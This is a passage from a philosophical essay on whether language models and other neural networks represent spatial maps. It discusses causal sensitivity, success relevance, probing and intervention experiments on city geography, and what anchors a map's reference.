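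Williams discusses causal sensitivity using an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activity, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and "China" tended to become "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

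The model could add a vector without responding to a relation between vectors. Williams speculates that it might calculate the difference between its vectors for "France" and "Paris", then apply that difference to "Poland". If so, the relation between the two vectors would affect the answer, as his condition requires. But the model might instead have learned a fixed instruction, "give the capital", without ever comparing the two vectors. Even if it does use this difference, it might not use the distance between its representations of any two cities, so researchers have to establish sensitivity to each relation separately.

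Sensitivity also doesn't fix what the relation is about, which is why Williams, like Shea, requires success relevance as well.

### When a country moves its capital

In Williams's best example, which is hypothetical, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, and it also keeps answering "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to give the correct capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

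To decide between the tasks, Williams asks what training rewarded. Shea treats animals the same way. A frog snaps at small black things in the air because such things have usually been food, so swallowing a pellet is a failure. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token of existing text, and training corrects it whenever it gives the actual token too low a probability. If the text says something false, training corrects the model for predicting a true continuation instead. Williams concludes that the task of a purely pre-trained model is to produce probable text.

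Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model. Developers may ask the raters to prefer helpful and honest answers. Williams argues that this gives truth a causal role in training, because raters reject some answers for being false.

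This is the weakest step, since raters can only reject what they believe to be false. Suppose that the raters have not heard about Kraków:

| Measure of success | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Failure | Success |
| The most probable next word | Success | Failure |
| The raters' approval | Success | Failure |

In this case, approval leads to the same conclusion as probability. Raters may also prefer a fluent, confident answer that is wrong to a clumsy one that is right. One could apply Williams's reasoning about the frog here and say that training stabilised whatever convinces the raters, and that truth mattered only when it convinced them.

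He could reply that raters usually believe that Warsaw is the capital because it is, but the same is true of the people who wrote the training text. In both kinds of training, the facts affect the model through what people believe, so the two differ less than he suggests. Unlike pre-training, feedback can discourage a falsehood that is common in writing when the raters know it is false. The case for truth as the measure of success is therefore stronger when raters look up the answer than when they go by how it sounds.

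### Moving one match at a time

A model's overall task does not settle what its internal states represent. Williams points out that a model could use facts about the world to predict text. To continue a story narrated by someone bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and introduce plausible mistakes. A model could instead rely only on which words go with which, even after training on human feedback.

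Williams's proposed test needs cases where the world and the word statistics differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter would adjust the activity in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust it to match the word statistics more closely. If the model exploits the match with the world, the first change should improve performance more than the second in at least one layer. Williams would measure performance by text prediction in a purely pre-trained model, and by the truth of the answers in one trained on human feedback.

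Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) partly address this question in *More than Correlation*. They used two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they gave GPT-Neo the name of a city followed by "is located in the country of". They changed the activity for the city at layer 12 in small steps, so that a probe would place the city closer to its true position. In a second condition, they changed the activity so that the probe would place the city further away.

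Moving the activity closer to the true position raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better geographical information helped little, but removing the information greatly reduced accuracy.

A simpler explanation could account for at least some of the difference. Movement towards the true position stops when the probe's error reaches zero, but movement away may have no limit. Suppose the activity is a single number, the true position is 0, and the probe's error is the square of the distance. If each step changes the activity by a tenth of the error's slope, a city that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and settles near 0. Moving away, it goes to 1.2, then 1.44, and is beyond two million after 80 steps. Chen and colleagues also took 80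 steps, and squared distance was one of their two error measures, though their numbers would differ. Activity so far outside its normal range could ruin the answers whatever it represents, much as a lesion can ruin a rat's navigation without showing that the rat has a map.

In a second, more specific experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then moved the activity for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, though not by enough to change the answer. Random changes had no such effect on the classifier's accuracy. This shows that the change reaches the last layer, but because the researchers added the classifier themselves, it does not show that GPT-Neo uses the change to predict words.

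Williams gives two reasons why Chen and colleagues' experiment was not his test. First, they judged the answers by the true country. On his account they should have measured probability, because neither model was trained on human feedback. This probably made little difference for most cities, since the true country is usually also the most likely word. Second, and more importantly, they altered only the match with geography and never compared it with a match to word statistics. People write about Buenos Aires in the same contexts as other South American cities, so moving Tokyo towards it could strengthen both matches at once.

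### Which of two identical rooms?

Even a successful version of Williams's test would not fully settle what a map is about, because structure alone cannot determine that. If two hotel rooms, one above the other, have the same walls, furniture and view, an accurate map of one is also an accurate map of the other. Something besides the structure, which can be called the map's anchor, has to make it a map of the lower room.

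Several things tie a rat's map to the lower room where it lives. The rat's place cells fire in response to that room's walls and landmarks, its steps across that floor update the map, and it keeps using the map because it has found food there. If someone carried the rat upstairs while it slept, it might look for food in the corresponding corner. We can call that a mistake because its map is of the room below.

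A text-only model can't use landmarks or its own movement to connect its map to the Earth. The map's structure narrows down what it could be about, because few other things would match the Earth's irregular geography by chance. But a mirror-image Earth would have all the same distances between cities. The statistics of place names are a more serious alternative, because they partly share the Earth's structure and are always present in the training text.

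The researcher's probe can't be what connects the model's map to the real globe either. It converts a model's activity into latitude and longitude only because Gurnee and Tegmark trained it on the true coordinates of thousands of places. When they left a country out of the training data, the probe could no longer recover that country's absolute position, which suggests that part of the connection came from the probe's training.

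The words themselves are a better candidate. A reviewer suggested to Williams that a model's state might correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. Williams replied that people often talk about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about things that are past, false or fictional. The kind of causal history that Coelho Mollo and Millière favour does not require the thing to be present when the word is used. People who lived in Warsaw wrote about it, others repeated what they wrote, and some of that text reached the model. Someone who has never been to Poland can think about Warsaw because of a similar history.

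On this view, text anchors the points of the map, and structure specifies how they are related. Shea's account of the rat is similar, with correlation anchoring the points and joint firing specifying their relations.

This counts against the idea that a mind sealed off from the world could represent it by resemblance alone. If such a mind contained a perfect plan of Warsaw, the plan would fit an identical city elsewhere equally well. Newman's objection to Russell applies here. At most, the mind could represent that something has this structure, not that Warsaw does. Søgaard's reply to the octopus thought experiment therefore needs something that connects a model's map to the particular thing it represents, as well as a structural match.

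But a language model is causally connected to the world through text, as the octopus is through the cable. The octopus receives the word "coconut" because someone on an island has seen coconuts. It is still disputed whether text alone can let a system refer to things it has had no other contact with. People who learn about Warsaw from books have seen other cities, and they intend to use the name as others do. If reference requires either that kind of experience or that intention, a text-only model's map may not be about anything in the world, however good it is.

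### Five systems and a globe

The verdicts below are my own application of these conditions, not findings from the literature. I include Llama-2's geography because it is the clearest case in which the world and word statistics are rival candidates for what the map is about.

| System | What its map could be about | What could anchor it |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | The room it is in | Landmarks, its own steps and the food it finds |
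| TEM | A simulated floor or family | The objects and labelled moves it receives |
| TEM-t | A simulated floor | The objects and labelled moves it receives |
| Random-walk GPT-2 | The simulated grid behind the walk in the prompt | The place names and direction words |
| Relational language models | The situation that the prompt describes | The names in the prompt |
| Llama-2 on geography | The Earth, or the statistics of place names | The history of the names |

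The rat has the best claim to represent something in the real world. Its map has a clear anchor, and getting around the room matters to the rat. Evidence for causal sensitivity is missing, because nobody has yet changed the links between place cells without also changing each cell's own firing.

In TEM, by contrast, the equations show what later processing responds to, but the world is simulated. TEM also relies on a different relation from the one Shea describes in the rat. Its weights for "east" turn the code for one place into the code for the next place east, which helps it succeed. Nearness between codes doesn't explain its success, because its recall would work best if different places had quite different codes.

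This is good reason to think that TEM represents simulated floors, but not that it represents a real room. Its units may resemble a rat's neurons, but no real room played any part in its training. A sceptic could say that a simulated floor is just a rule for producing sequences of objects, so TEM represents only the sequences. This objection makes little difference, because the researchers placed the objects at random in each world, so the layout is the only lasting source of statistics about which object goes with which. We still lack an experiment that alters the trained network's weights for one move and then rebuilds the floor to fit, as in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's imagined test of the rat and its maze.

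TEM-t uses its position encodings in the same way, so the same conclusion applies and the same experiment is needed. Even without a lattice, any encoding that returned to the same value at the same place, and differed elsewhere, would let TEM-t retrieve the right memory. To show that the lattice carries content, an experimenter would also need to disrupt it while preserving those two properties. There is even less reason to count the place-like memory units as a map on their own, since each one points to a single memory.

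The random-walk GPT-2's map is more plausibly about the grid than about word statistics, because the place names were new in every sequence and training rewarded steps that the grid allows. But there is still no evidence that shifting a place's coordinates changes the model's prediction to match.

Its sister network shows why plots of activity should be interpreted cautiously. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the shortest-path network had nearly identical activity for places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. Yet it performed its familiar task perfectly, so it must have distinguished those places in a way that the plot did not show.

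Qin and colleagues' work on relational language models provides the best evidence of causal sensitivity in any of the artificial systems. When they swapped two people's roles in the models' internal activity, the answers changed to match. The models did as well with made-up names, so their states are probably about the situation the prompt describes. If the prompt mentions an Alice who doesn't exist, the model's state is about her only as a reader's thoughts are about a character in a novel. If a user is describing her own family, whether the state is about those people depends on whether text can pass on reference.

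We lack evidence that the models use a connected structure rather than a list of separate links, and an experiment on the positions of objects shows why such evidence is hard to get. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shifting a model's activity along spatial directions changed its answers as intended in 74.3 per cent of 600 cases. The shifts always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 cases for "behind". The researchers changed the activity at the final token, just before the answer, so they may have made the word "above" more likely without moving anything in an internal model of the scene.

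Of these cases, Llama-2's geography has the weakest claim to represent what it seems to be about. It matches the Earth, but fixed word associations account for much of the match, and the single-unit experiments do not show that the model uses distances between places. Williams describes Gurnee and Tegmark as having trained the models on texts about places and dates, but they probed base models that had learned from general text, so on his account the model succeeds when it produces probable text. His comparison between the map's match with the Earth and its match with word associations has yet to be made. Barenholtz suggests suitable test items, such as places that are not where their names and associations would suggest. For example, researchers could test whether the model treats a Philippine town with a Spanish name as a neighbour of Manila or of Madrid.
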